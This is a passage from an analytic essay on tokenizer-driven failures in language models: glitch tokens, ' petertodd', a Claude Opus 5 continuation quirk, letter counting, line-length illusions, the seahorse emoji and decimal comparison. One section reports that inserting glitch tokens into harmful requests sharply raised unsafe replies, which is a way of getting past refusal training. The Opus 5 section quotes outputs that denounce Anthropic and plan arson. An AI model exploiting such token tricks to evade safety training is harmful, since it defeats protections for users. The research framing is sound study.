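Suppose a token originally passes four of the twelve prompts, and a three-token replacement fixes six of the eight failures. If the replacement breaks none of the four successes, it scores 0.5 − 0 − 0.005 = 0.495. If it breaks one, its score falls to −0.005, and the method rejects it because it accepts only scores above 0.05. The best candidate must pass four more prompts before the method stores it. Tang and colleagues measure the final result on prompts not used to choose the replacement.

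This repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens on average, ranging from 80.50% to 91.04% across the ten models. The share of each vocabulary that failed fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. Normal tokens can't get worse in this test because the method doesn't change them.

Only the tokens changed, while the weights, wording and instructions stayed the same. So when a replacement works, the original failure must come from how the model processes that one token, not from ignorance of the string or anything about the assistant's character. On the spelling and counting tasks, the gain may also come from shorter pieces giving the model more information about the letters. But the repair rate is nearly as high, at 82.24%, for tokens the model had failed to repeat, a task where spelling matters less.

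The result does not show that every failure comes from a single neglected row. In the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it, replacing each glitch token with the two pieces from its last merge, without searching for a better split, repaired only 38% to 44% of the tokens. Splitting tokens into characters or bytes repaired at most 54%. This may be partly because the pieces are often faulty themselves. The search succeeds partly because it uses only pieces that pass all three tasks and tries several splits for each token. About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens, mostly very short ones, have no alternative sequence.

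Replacing tokens also helped with tasks closer to ordinary use. Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models on questions about a named thing, exact copying and code completion. Replacing the tokens raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. They also inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. Another language model, which agreed with human judges 93% of the time, rated 23.4% of the replies unsafe, compared with 6.1% after the tokens were replaced. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests as part of their character, but here the chance of a refusal depended on a change that no reader of the request could see.

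### The " petertodd" completions

One token on Rumbelow and Watkins's list, " petertodd", gained a reputation of its own. When they asked the GPT-3 model to repeat it immediately, the model spelled out, letter by letter with hyphens, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. In April 2023 Watkins wrote a post about the token, *The ' petertodd' phenomenon*. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023), the forum's index of posts on the subject, lists it alongside later posts about the token's "last stand" and about a "duality" between " petertodd" and another token on the list, " Leilan". Those titles describe the tokens almost as characters in a story.

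People read a persona into this token because the model replied with a complete, despairing sentence instead of copying the token, and because the token looks like a person's name. Most other glitch tokens produced evasions or nonsense words, which don't suggest a particular personality. A reader who explains the failure by revising the model's motives, as Dennett said people do, will conclude that something inside the model is unhappy and that the token let it speak.

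The embedding account explains a good deal of this. If a token's row in the embedding table carries almost no information, the prompt still contains a request to repeat something, but the model cannot recover what, so "I can't hear you" is a sensible continuation. The account also helps explain why the GPT-3 model sometimes named a different glitch token from the one in the prompt. In GPT-J, a public model with the same tokenizer, more than two dozen of the strange tokens lay within 0.065 of the centre of the table. No two of them can therefore be more than 0.13 apart, and a model could easily mistake one for another. If GPT-3's table was similar, this closeness is enough to explain the mix-ups.

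But the account doesn't explain why this token produced despair. " petertodd" is not among the fifty tokens nearest the centre in GPT-J, so it may have had some training. Brady Pelkey, a colleague of Rumbelow and Watkins, thought that GPT had been trained on petertodd.org and had inconsistently learned what its owner's posts were like. An embedding row that was updated only a few times in training might carry faint and distorted associations, which the model then filled out into a sentence. That is a guess, and testing it would have required GPT-3's weights and training text. In any case, the sentence is not evidence about the website's owner.

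People also chose which completions to share. Combining 141 tokens with twelve wordings gave about 1,700 prompts, not counting repeated attempts, and a few ominous sentences would stand out among so many. Other requests to repeat " petertodd" produced "N-U-T-M-A-N" and several variations on nuts, which don't suggest a dark character.

GlitchPatch suggests a better test than reading more completions. An experimenter with access to the weights could enter the same name as two ordinary tokens, such as " peter" and "todd", and see whether the despair remained. It should remain if a hidden character is responding to the name, and disappear if it comes from the original token's row in the embedding matrix. Splitting the name into " pet" and "ertodd" might only exchange one glitch for another, because "ertodd" is also on the list of strange tokens.

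### Reported cases in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Their evidence for GPT-5 is the repetition failure described above. For GPT-6 they cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum, whose title describes an infinite loop of token repetition. A model can also get stuck in a loop on ordinary text, so a loop alone does not indicate a glitch token.

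*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a LessWrong post by Hruss, describes odd behavior in Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The trigger is an unfinished message rather than a faulty token. If a user sends only "see the below" followed by a dash, the model often replies with text that seems to continue the user's message, such as a story or an account of somebody's personal troubles. When the user asks why, the model attributes the text to the user. Hruss compares this to the way a base model continues text. Several readers could not reproduce the effect, and others could do so only through the API.

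The most detailed measurements are in a blog post from Austin's Nerdy Things, *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026). The blogger had Claude Opus 5 itself run the tests and draft the analysis, and only another language model has reviewed the work, so the numbers need independent confirmation. A message of three hyphens, which the formatting language Markdown treats as a dividing line, drew replies averaging 1,326 tokens. One or two hyphens, which have no such meaning in Markdown, drew replies of under 100 tokens noting that the message seemed empty. The HTML code for a dividing line had no effect either. The model seems to treat the three hyphens as part of an unfinished document. When the message ended in the middle of a document header, with the word "post", some replies began with "_id", turning the user's last word into "post_id".

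Unlike the failure to copy " SolidGoldMagikarp", the effect also changes when the model is given relevant information. With no system prompt (the operator's opening instructions), Opus 5 wrote a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 replies. After one line telling it that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it did so in none of 24. "You are a helpful assistant" was not enough, and in one setting Opus 5 still wrote a document in 9 of 12 replies. The agent description fits these results reasonably well, because the line that worked contained the relevant fact, and a system with no reason to expect a conversation may take a fragment for a document. But the agent description gives no reason to expect a difference between two hyphens and three.

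As with " petertodd", some of the output looked like a confession. Nicholls (2026), in *What Claude Saw Below*, generated several hundred replies, many of them about delusions and people losing touch with reality. One, apparently in Claude's own voice, called Anthropic a fraud, planned to burn it down and then added "That's not mine." Nicholls studies delusions that involve chatbots, and the software had given the model saved notes about his work and family. The replies rearranged this material, sometimes with Nicholls as the patient. He doesn't think they revealed a hidden Claude. Replies to bare hyphens, without the notes, kept returning to mapmakers and invented places instead, and a hidden character with fixed preoccupations should have shown them in both settings.

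Readers on LessWrong saw a similar concentration of mental illness, flattery and attempts to break the model's rules, and one suggested that the text came from a safety stage of post-training. Another replied that people are more likely to post text like this than recipes. That objection applies less to Nicholls, who counted themes in the replies he received from the model, though his notes made those replies more likely to touch on his subject. Nicholls disagrees with the blog's claim that the model's safety training stayed intact. In his replies, the model never complied with a harmful request when it was playing Claude, but it wrote distressing scenes, including one in which he took a deliberate overdose.

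## Spelling and counting letters when text arrives as tokens

Glitch tokens are a small part of a vocabulary, but tokenizers also hide the letters of ordinary words. By 2024, chatbots that could write a passable sonnet were known for saying that "strawberry" contains two r's. This baffles people because someone who uses a word well can usually spell it, and anyone who can spell it can count its letters.

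### "Strawberry" as the model receives it

Tokenizers typically cut "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), though some cut it differently. A person who saw those pieces would find no r in the first, one in the second and two in the third. The model receives only the pieces' numbers in the vocabulary, such as 302, 1618 and 19772 (invented examples). Nobody could work out the count of three from these numbers alone, because they don't depend on spelling. If the developers had shuffled the vocabulary before training, the same pieces would have different numbers.

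Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) write in *CUTE* that language models "lack direct access to the characters composing their tokens." A model can therefore use a token's letters only if training has stored some information about them in the token's embedding or in the other weights. To count the r's in "strawberry", for example, the model must have learned that the token "raw" has one r and "berry" has two, and then add them.

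A model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. In a transcript from *State Stream Transformer*, a conventional model asked to count step by step correctly wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, then wrote that it saw one R and concluded that there were two. By then the letters were in its context, probably as separate tokens, so it no longer had to recall the spelling. The paper suggests that the error came from tokenization combined with poorly trained reasoning, and that the model fell back on a familiar answer, but a single transcript can't confirm this.

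### How models learn to spell

Models can learn some spelling from text that spells words out, such as language lessons, explanations of acronyms and arguments about typos, but such text is rare. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) compares spelling to common-sense facts that people seldom write down because every reader knows them. Writers don't need to mention that "berry" contains two r's, because readers can see the letters.

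Tokenizers also reveal some spelling by accident. They may keep a word whole in one sentence but split it in another, where it is misspelled or has a different ending. According to *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), Kaushal and Mahowald found in 2022 that they could detect individual letters from a token's embedding, and attributed this to such variation. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) altered the training data and the tokenizers and identified two sources of spelling knowledge: the statistical traces that merge rules leave, and the association between the forms of words and their meanings. For example, many English words for small fruits end in "berry".

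These sources would give a model patchy knowledge of spelling, because a common word appears in many forms and contexts, while a rarer token may almost never appear beside its own letters.

Cosma and colleagues describe the shortage of evidence about spelling using mutual information, which also underlies the measure of a leak. Let W be a word, C its sequence of letters and X the text around it. The word and its spelling determine each other, so I(W; C) is at its maximum. They argue that I(X; C), the information that the surrounding text carries about the letters, is close to zero. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the surrounding text helps to predict the word, and the word determines its letters. Their argument works better as a claim about the learner, because a model that sees only tokens can learn which word fits a context without learning the word's letters.

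To watch models learn that link, they trained small models, with about 10 million parameters, on 19 artificial tasks. Seven involved whole words, such as reversing their order, and twelve involved letters, such as removing every r from "Strawberries are red and sweet." to get "Stawbeies ae ed and sweet." None required counting. Each vocabulary contained between 256 and 32,768 invented words, all of the same length (four, six or eight characters). When a task altered a word's letters, the tokenizer split the result into single characters, which gave the model occasional evidence of which characters the whole token contained.

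The models learned the letter tasks suddenly and late in training, and even later when their vocabularies were larger. Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden improvement with percolation theory, which describes how a network abruptly becomes connected once it has enough links. When they added a small module that supplied each token's letters, the models learned the tasks early at every vocabulary size. Since the rest of the model stayed the same, this is good evidence that a lack of information about letters had delayed learning. However, the invented words had no meanings or grammar, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how quickly a large model learns spelling from real text.

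### Counting letters and finding them

Uzan and Pinter tested larger models on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters sampled from real text. They asked how often a letter occurs in a string, how many different letters the string has, and where a given letter first and last appears. They set the temperature to 0 and told the models to reply with only a number, so the models could not spell the string out first. All seven models date from 2023 and 2024, and the table shows four of them and the average for all seven.

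| Model | Count one letter | Count different letters | Find first position | Find last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.2% | 44.8% | 54.2% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 38.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.7% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
| Average of seven models | 77.3% | 48.0% | 43.6% | 32.4% |

The strawberry question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks. The scores for that task may overstate the models' ability, because most letters in a short word occur only once and a model that always answered 1 would often be right. Accuracy fell as the correct count rose, with an average correlation of −0.307, and the models tended to undercount. "Strawberry" is therefore a hard case for this task, since it is as long as any string in the benchmark and has three r's.

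The number of tokens in a word hardly mattered for counting a letter, with an average correlation of −0.048. Token length mattered more for finding a letter's position. GPT-4o found the position less often when the letter was in a longer token, with correlations of −0.245 for first positions and −0.259 for last positions. These correlations account for only about 6 or 7% of the variation in whether an answer is right.

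Researchers disagree about how far tokenization is to blame. Uzan and Pinter list Wang, Fu and colleagues (*StringLLM*, 2024) among those who consider it crucial, and Xu and Ma (*LLM The Genius Paradox*, 2024) among those who find it insignificant. Some earlier experiments inserted special characters to make the tokenizer separate the letters. Uzan and Pinter object that this also makes the input longer and unlike the text the models were trained on, so they left the strings unchanged and relied on correlations.

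All seven models use byte-pair encoding, so the study compares only different ways of cutting a word into tokens. It shows that the number of tokens in a word has little effect on counting, but not how well the same models would count if they received letters. Cosma and colleagues came closer to testing that with small models, and found that receiving letters helped.

### Keeping track of the length of a line

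Models learn to measure text when that helps them predict it. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and to predict where a line breaks, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, explains how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

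In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 with its space, so the model should predict a line break first. If the text says atomic number 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46.

The model starts from embeddings that carry information about each token's length. For the first few tokens of a line, several attention heads in the first layer attend only to the previous line break, and after that they divide their attention between the break and recent tokens. This split amounts to an estimate of how many tokens have passed, which each head multiplies by the average token length of about four characters and adjusts for longer or shorter tokens. Different heads cover different distances.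 Five heads in the first layer together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

The model represents the number of characters so far in a line as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions of its internal activity. If it used a single value that grew along the line, representing up to 150 characters would require either a very large value or neighbouring counts too close to tell apart. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features that each respond to a stretch of the curve. For example, one responds to counts of about 35 to 55, and another to about 45 to 65.

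The model also measures the previous lines to get the width limit. Other attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line up, slightly offset, with the curve for the limit, so they attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One of these heads would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but several with different offsets can tell them apart. Late in the computation, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the next word and favours a line break if the word won't fit.

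Two interventions support this account. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the model's activity that encodes the count with its average value for other counts, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. When they deleted that part, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

They then used the mechanism to look for a case where the model would fail. On a wider range of text, they noticed that some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended to "@@" instead. In the files that programmers use to record changes to code, "@@" marks a place where a count might sensibly restart. When they put "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next line break properly.

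Most of the 180 two-character strings inserted at the same places lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly strings from code or separators, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the prediction more. Inserting "@@" misled the model even when it was asked directly which of two lines was shorter.

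Gurnee and colleagues call these cases visual illusions, though they do not claim a direct analogy with human vision. They suggest that in both the model and human vision, a cue that is usually informative distorts an estimate when it appears in the wrong place. This is a clear abstraction leak, since no one could predict from an assistant's traits that "@@" will distort its estimate of length when most other pairs of characters won't. The researchers also had the explanation before they found the failure. However, the 180-string test used one passage and one model, and outsiders can't inspect that model's weights.

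In the study, Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters in a line is approximate. After about the second layer, it is typically off by about five characters, and later steps have to work with that estimate. Ordinary text gives models constant practice at judging line lengths but hardly any at counting letters, which may help explain why they miscount the r's in "strawberry".

### The seahorse emoji

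Models can also run into trouble on the output side, because the final table only scores tokens that exist. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse, but in 2025 users found that many chatbots promised to produce one anyway. In one posted exchange, GPT-5 offered a unicorn, a dragon, a shrimp and a horse, rejecting each in turn. It then gave a jellyfish as its final answer and retracted that too.

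The blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes the researcher Theia Vogel, who suggests that models may have picked up the belief that a seahorse emoji exists from the many people who share it, or generalised from the other sea animals in Unicode. A proposal to add the emoji was rejected in 2018. A false belief would explain why a chatbot says the emoji exists, but not why it then produces a series of wrong animals. A person with the same belief would search the keyboard, find no seahorse and not send a different animal instead.

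Vogel used the logit lens, which applies a model's final scoring table to its intermediate layers, to see which tokens those layers favour. According to Spicker's (2026) account of this analysis in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, the layers build up something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", for which the table has no matching row. The webpage *Is there a seahorse emoji?* includes a similar explanation by Brian Huang.

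Suppose that the model's list before the final table has just three values: 1 for "horse", 1 for "sea" and 2 for "emoji". The model scores each token by multiplying the token's own three values by the matching values in this list and adding the products.

| Candidate | Horse | Sea | Emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Fish emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
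| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The last row would be chosen, but it isn't in the table, so the software prints a horse or a fish. (Real emoji often take several tokens, so the actual process is messier.) At the next step the model reads what it has produced. The text now has the wrong animal where a seahorse should be, and a likely continuation is an admission of the error followed by another attempt. The model builds the same combination again and fails in the same way. The loop ends if the model happens to write that no such emoji exists, as it eventually does in some replies.

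Journalists described the same replies in terms of motives. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* described the chatbot as "very keen to find a definitive answer" rather than admit ignorance. Futurism wrote of stammering and linked the replies to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Vogel also used the phrase "freak out" for language models in the title of a post. A sycophantic assistant might well claim that the emoji exists, but it would have little reason to keep saying that its own answers were wrong. Panic fits the tone better but doesn't predict which symbols will appear. The vocabulary account predicts symbols close to the missing emoji, which fits the fish and horses, though the parrot that another chatbot offered is harder to explain.

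The logit lens shows what the layers were representing, which is weaker evidence than the interventions on line length. Asking models for other plausible emoji that Unicode lacks would test the account further. If it is right, the same kind of loop should appear whenever a model is confident that the emoji exists, and the wrong emoji should resemble the missing one.

### What a user can infer from such an error

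A language model can know a word's meaning without knowing its letters, so failing to count the letters in "strawberry" is poor evidence of wider ignorance in a chatbot, though it would be a reason to doubt a person's education. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which a tokenizer might cut into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east, yet models still seem to understand the word. They propose that early layers assemble such pieces into a single word-like representation.

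Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that skill with strings is largely separate from general knowledge. They gave three models extra training on string tasks, and the models' average accuracy rose by 39 to 57 percentage points. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. The models answered the string questions by writing short programs, so part of the gain may be in programming rather than in knowledge of letters.

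A letter-counting error is better evidence about tasks that depend on what is inside a token than about other tasks. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) lists such tasks, involving multi-digit numbers, spelling mistakes, abbreviations, rhyming and wordplay. A user who has seen a chatbot miscount letters has good reason to check its anagrams, but the miscount is little reason to doubt its account of how strawberries grow.

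Users can infer even less about a model's spelling ability from a correct answer. By November 2025 the leading chatbots answered the plain strawberry question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that slight variations, such as an extra r in the word, could still cause errors. It also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on that question. Behaviour can also change with the tokenizer. In April 2026, Willison found that the same text came to 5,039 tokens in Claude Opus 4.6 and 7,335 in its successor, Opus 4.7, so a word that confused one version might be split into different tokens in the next.

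Uzan and Pinter note that asking a model to spell the word first, or to use a code interpreter, reduces these errors. Running code is safer because the program counts the actual characters, whereas a model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters.

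## Why a model says 9.11 is larger than 9.9

In 2024, many chatbots that did well on mathematics tests answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) reproduced the mistake in GPT-4o and Llama 3, which gave the wrong answer first and then defended it. A post from Hugging Face reported that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, made it too. Some researchers use 9.8 instead of 9.9, but the error is the same, because eight tenths is also much more than eleven hundredths. The agent description doesn't predict the error, since anyone who can solve an equation should be able to compare two decimals.

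### Ways to get the wrong answer

In many kinds of text, 9.11 comes after 9.9. Version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.9, 11 September follows 9 September, and Bible verse 9:11 follows 9:9. The blog post *LLM arithmetic* (2025) uses dates and Bible verses to explain why models get 3.9 − 3.11 wrong. On this account, the model treats the 9 as 09 instead of 90, which would give 3.09 − 3.11 = −0.02 instead of the correct 0.79. The blogger predicted that models would do better if the question were marked as mathematical, and wrote it in TeX, a typesetting language that marks formulas with dollar signs. Every model the blogger tried then got it right, including those that had failed in plain text. The post gives no counts, and dollar signs also suggest prices, where 3.9 would mean 3.90. A better test would also put the subtraction between symbols that suggest neither mathematics nor money.

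A model can also reach the wrong answer while stating that it is comparing decimals. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces the working of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on 9.11 and 9.8. The model wrote that the whole-number parts were equal, then concluded that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Version numbers are ordered the same way, but here the model had not misread the question as one about software or dates.

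Another explanation is tokenization. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". A model that compared only the last tokens would conclude that 9.11 is larger, because 11 is larger than 9. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) gives this explanation without a causal test. The Hugging Face post also suggests tokenization as a cause, and reports that adding a few lines of code to Llama 3's tokenizer improved the model's arithmetic.

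Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. Its last tokens for 9.11 and 9.8 are "1" and "8", and comparing those would give the right answer. The error in its written working must therefore come from something else, perhaps from treating the "11" in 9.11 as eleven, which a model could learn to do with any tokenizer.

### How models store numbers

Several researchers have looked for the cause in how models represent numbers. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes that Llama 3 8B makes in arithmetic. In their example, the correct sum is 833, and the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Its wrong answers tend to have one wrong digit, often not the last. If the model stored each sum as a single quantity with some noise, most mistakes would be near misses such as 834.

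The same pattern appeared when the model compared whole numbers below 1,000 that differ in one digit. It was wrong in 6% of cases when the units differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If the model represented each number as a noisy quantity, 121 and 122 would be much harder for it to tell apart than 121 and 821.

Levy and Geva then trained probes, which are simple formulas that read a quantity from a model's internal lists of numbers. Each probe looked for a digit t as a point on a circle:

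digit t → (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

On this circle 9 is next to 0, and 5 is opposite 0. The probes recovered every digit of a number they had not been trained on about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. To check whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B sums such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Choosing a number at random would succeed about 0.1% of the time, so the circles affect the output, but the model probably has other ways of storing numbers.

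A model that stores digits separately could still compare 9.11 and 9.9 correctly. If it compared them place by place, the first digits would match and the 9 in the tenths place would be larger than the 1. The wrong answer requires the model to line up the digits as it would for whole numbers, so that the first 1 in "11" counts as a ten and the 9 as a unit. Levy and Geva did not test this, since they studied only whole numbers and left fractions to future work. Their account also predicts errors scattered across the digits, whereas the decimal error nearly always goes in one direction.

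*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) describes a different mechanism, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses to pick the larger of two whole numbers with different first digits. The model represents each number's size as a point along a straight line. One attention head copies the first number's size to the second number's token position, where the two sizes together form a point on a plane. A few neurons in the feed-forward networks then compare the two sizes within limited ranges, and other neurons combine these partial comparisons into one result.

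Hindupur and colleagues tested how the model picks the larger number by copying internal values from one run into another. When they copied values from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied values indicated that the first number was larger, and the model then read the first number from the second run's prompt. So the model first works out which position holds the larger number, and then copies the number in that position.

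Qwen2.5 compares whole numbers by size even though it receives their digits one at a time, which is evidence against a purely digit-by-digit account of comparison. This may still be compatible with evidence that models represent numbers digit by digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a generalised helix. A helix circles as it climbs, like a spiral staircase, so a model could use the circular part for digits and the straight part for size.

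### Suppressing the Bible verses

In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce released Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct respond strongly to a prompt, groups them by topic and lets the user turn groups down. When the model wrongly said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, the active groups included neurons that Transluce had labelled as related to the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. Turning these down led the model to answer correctly.

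Transluce changed the model's activity and the answer changed, which is stronger evidence for the dates-and-verses explanation than the resemblance between 9.11 and 9:11 alone. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the neuron labels. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a language model trained to describe neurons wrote the labels, and that they were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. A neuron that responds to "9:11" in a Bible may also respond to other pairs of numbers with a mark between them. Turning it down could then affect how the model reads any such pair, even if concepts related to the Bible play no role.

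A change that merely made the model favour the shorter number would also correct its comparison of 9.8 and 9.11, but it would make the model wrongly choose 9.8 over 9.81. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to include pairs in which the longer number is larger, and to turn down the same number of randomly chosen neurons as a control.

A reader of *Introducing Transluce* used the tool on a different error, Llama's answer that "berry" contains no r's. The active neurons included groups related to currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly counted two r's. This fits the idea that a competing reading of the text causes some of these mistakes, though suppressing other neurons might also have worked.

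### A reported repair at layer 10

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, asking it "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" 1,000 times in each of three formats at a temperature of 0. The model was wrong every time when "Q:" and "A:" surrounded the question, 95% of the time with the chat template, and never in a plain format that ended with "Answer:". A helpful assistant has no reason to rank numbers differently because of the labels around a question. Between the question-and-answer and plain formats, the format alone determined whether the model was right, so the leak would be one full bit if the two were equally common.

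To find the cause, Sandoval saved the output of the attention heads in layer 10 of the model's 32 layers while it processed the plain format. Inserting that output into the question-and-answer run corrected the answer in all 1,000 attempts. Doing the same at layer 9 or 11 did not help, and copying a whole layer's activity, including the feed-forward part, produced gibberish such as "phpphp". Copying attention output from the failing format into the plain one produced the error. If these results hold, something in the layer 10 attention output decides the answer. The results don't show how the model compares the numbers, since the inserted values came from a run that was already going to produce the right answer.

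Sandoval also tried the question-and-answer format with other pairs of numbers. The table compares the results with the rule from Qwen's working, which treats the digits after the decimal point as a whole number.

| Pair | Correct answer | Answer under the whole-number rule | Model's answer in Q&A format | Repair at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | Wrong | Worked |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.12 | Right | Not needed |
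| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.85 | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.4 | 3.25 | Right | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.9 | 10.11 | Wrong | Failed |

The model made the error on two of the five pairs, and the repair worked on one of those two. The paper claims success on 80% of pairs, which matches the results only if the three pairs that needed no repair count as successes. The explanations of the error also fit the table poorly. The whole-number rule predicts a wrong answer for all five pairs, and so does comparing last tokens, since Llama 3 has single tokens for 12, 25 and 85. Dates don't separate the pairs either, because 12 August and 25 March are dates just as 11 September is. Both failures involve a number ending in ".11", so that string may play a role, but five pairs are too few to tell.

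The thousand runs add little because repeating one prompt at a temperature of 0 is close to making the same observation again. Sandoval's 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for the repair therefore applies to one prompt and is weak evidence about decimals in general. An error rate of 95% is odd at this temperature, unless rounding errors sometimes changed which of two nearly tied tokens the model chose. For a comparison of other models, Sandoval ran each one ten times and reported rates such as 25% and 85%, which ten runs cannot produce.

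The appendix presents the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the simple format that always succeeds, but according to the main text this prompt always fails. The chat prompt printed beside it lacks the token that ends the user's message in Llama's template. Sandoval may only have shortened the prompt for print, but if the token was also missing when the model was run, that could have changed the answer.

The claim in the paper's title is its least plausible. Sandoval concludes that the even-numbered heads in layer 10 can compare numbers, that the odd-numbered heads cannot, and that any eight of the sixteen even heads are enough for the repair. But elsewhere Sandoval writes that the repair needs all 32 heads, and a figure caption lists individual even heads as completely successful. Sandoval also describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times, which would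 take about 6.5 million runs, but reports a total of "more than 3,000". A head's number only reflects where its weights are stored in memory, so there is no reason training would sort heads into odd and even.

Sandoval also used the logit lens to find where the formats diverge. At layer 25 the plain format strongly favoured "9", which Sandoval treats as the start of the correct answer, 9.8. But 9.11 also starts with "9", so this shows only that the model was about to write one of the two numbers.

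The paper is a single-author preprint about one small model, and its findings about the layer 10 repair and the even heads need independent reproduction before anyone relies on them. The format effect is more believable because others have also seen the answer change with the layout of the question.

### Which number does the model believe is larger?

Xie found that a Claude model answered "Is 9.11 > 9.9?" correctly when asked normally, but incorrectly when told to give the answer before the reasoning. When the answer comes first, the model can't use written reasoning to reach it. In a small test of 30 other questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave conflicting answers to 7, depending on whether Xie asked for the answer or the reasoning first.

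Dennett's standard for ascribing a belief is whether doing so helps to predict behaviour. Neither the belief that 9.11 is larger nor the belief that 9.8 is larger predicts Llama's answers across formats, because it answered correctly in Sandoval's plain format and incorrectly in the question-and-answer format. A schoolchild who had learned the whole-number rule would get the question wrong however the teacher laid out the page, so we could reasonably say that the child had a false belief about decimals.

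The agent description doesn't fully explain the error, even if we suppose that the model knows how both decimals and version numbers work and sometimes misjudges which the user means. The model would then correct itself when the user made the meaning clear, which fits the improvement with TeX. But Qwen wrote that it was comparing decimals and still went wrong. The supposition also doesn't explain why the labels "Q:" and "A:" would suggest version numbers. Attributing the belief to the character instead of the model, as Shanahan and colleagues propose, doesn't help here, because the same knowledgeable assistant is answering in both formats.

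A model may also contain the right information and not use it when it answers. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked several small open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Yet a simple classifier, given the models' internal activity after the same pairs of numbers, picked the larger one more than 90% of the time. Models on which the classifier was less accurate also gave worse answers.

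Yuchi and colleagues trained the classifier on the correct rankings, so it may extract information that the model's own later layers never use. Its success therefore doesn't show that these models know which number is larger and fail to say it. Hindupur and colleagues have better evidence on this point, since moving a number along the model's internal line changed its answer, but they tested only whole numbers. Repeating their experiment with decimals would help locate the fault. If the model places 9.11 further along the line than 9.9, it has stored the wrong size, which is roughly what Ni's survey supposes. If it places 9.11 lower and still answers 9.11, the mistake happens later, in the comparison or in writing the answer. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to report how often a model gets the question right in each format than to say which number it believes is larger.

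### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

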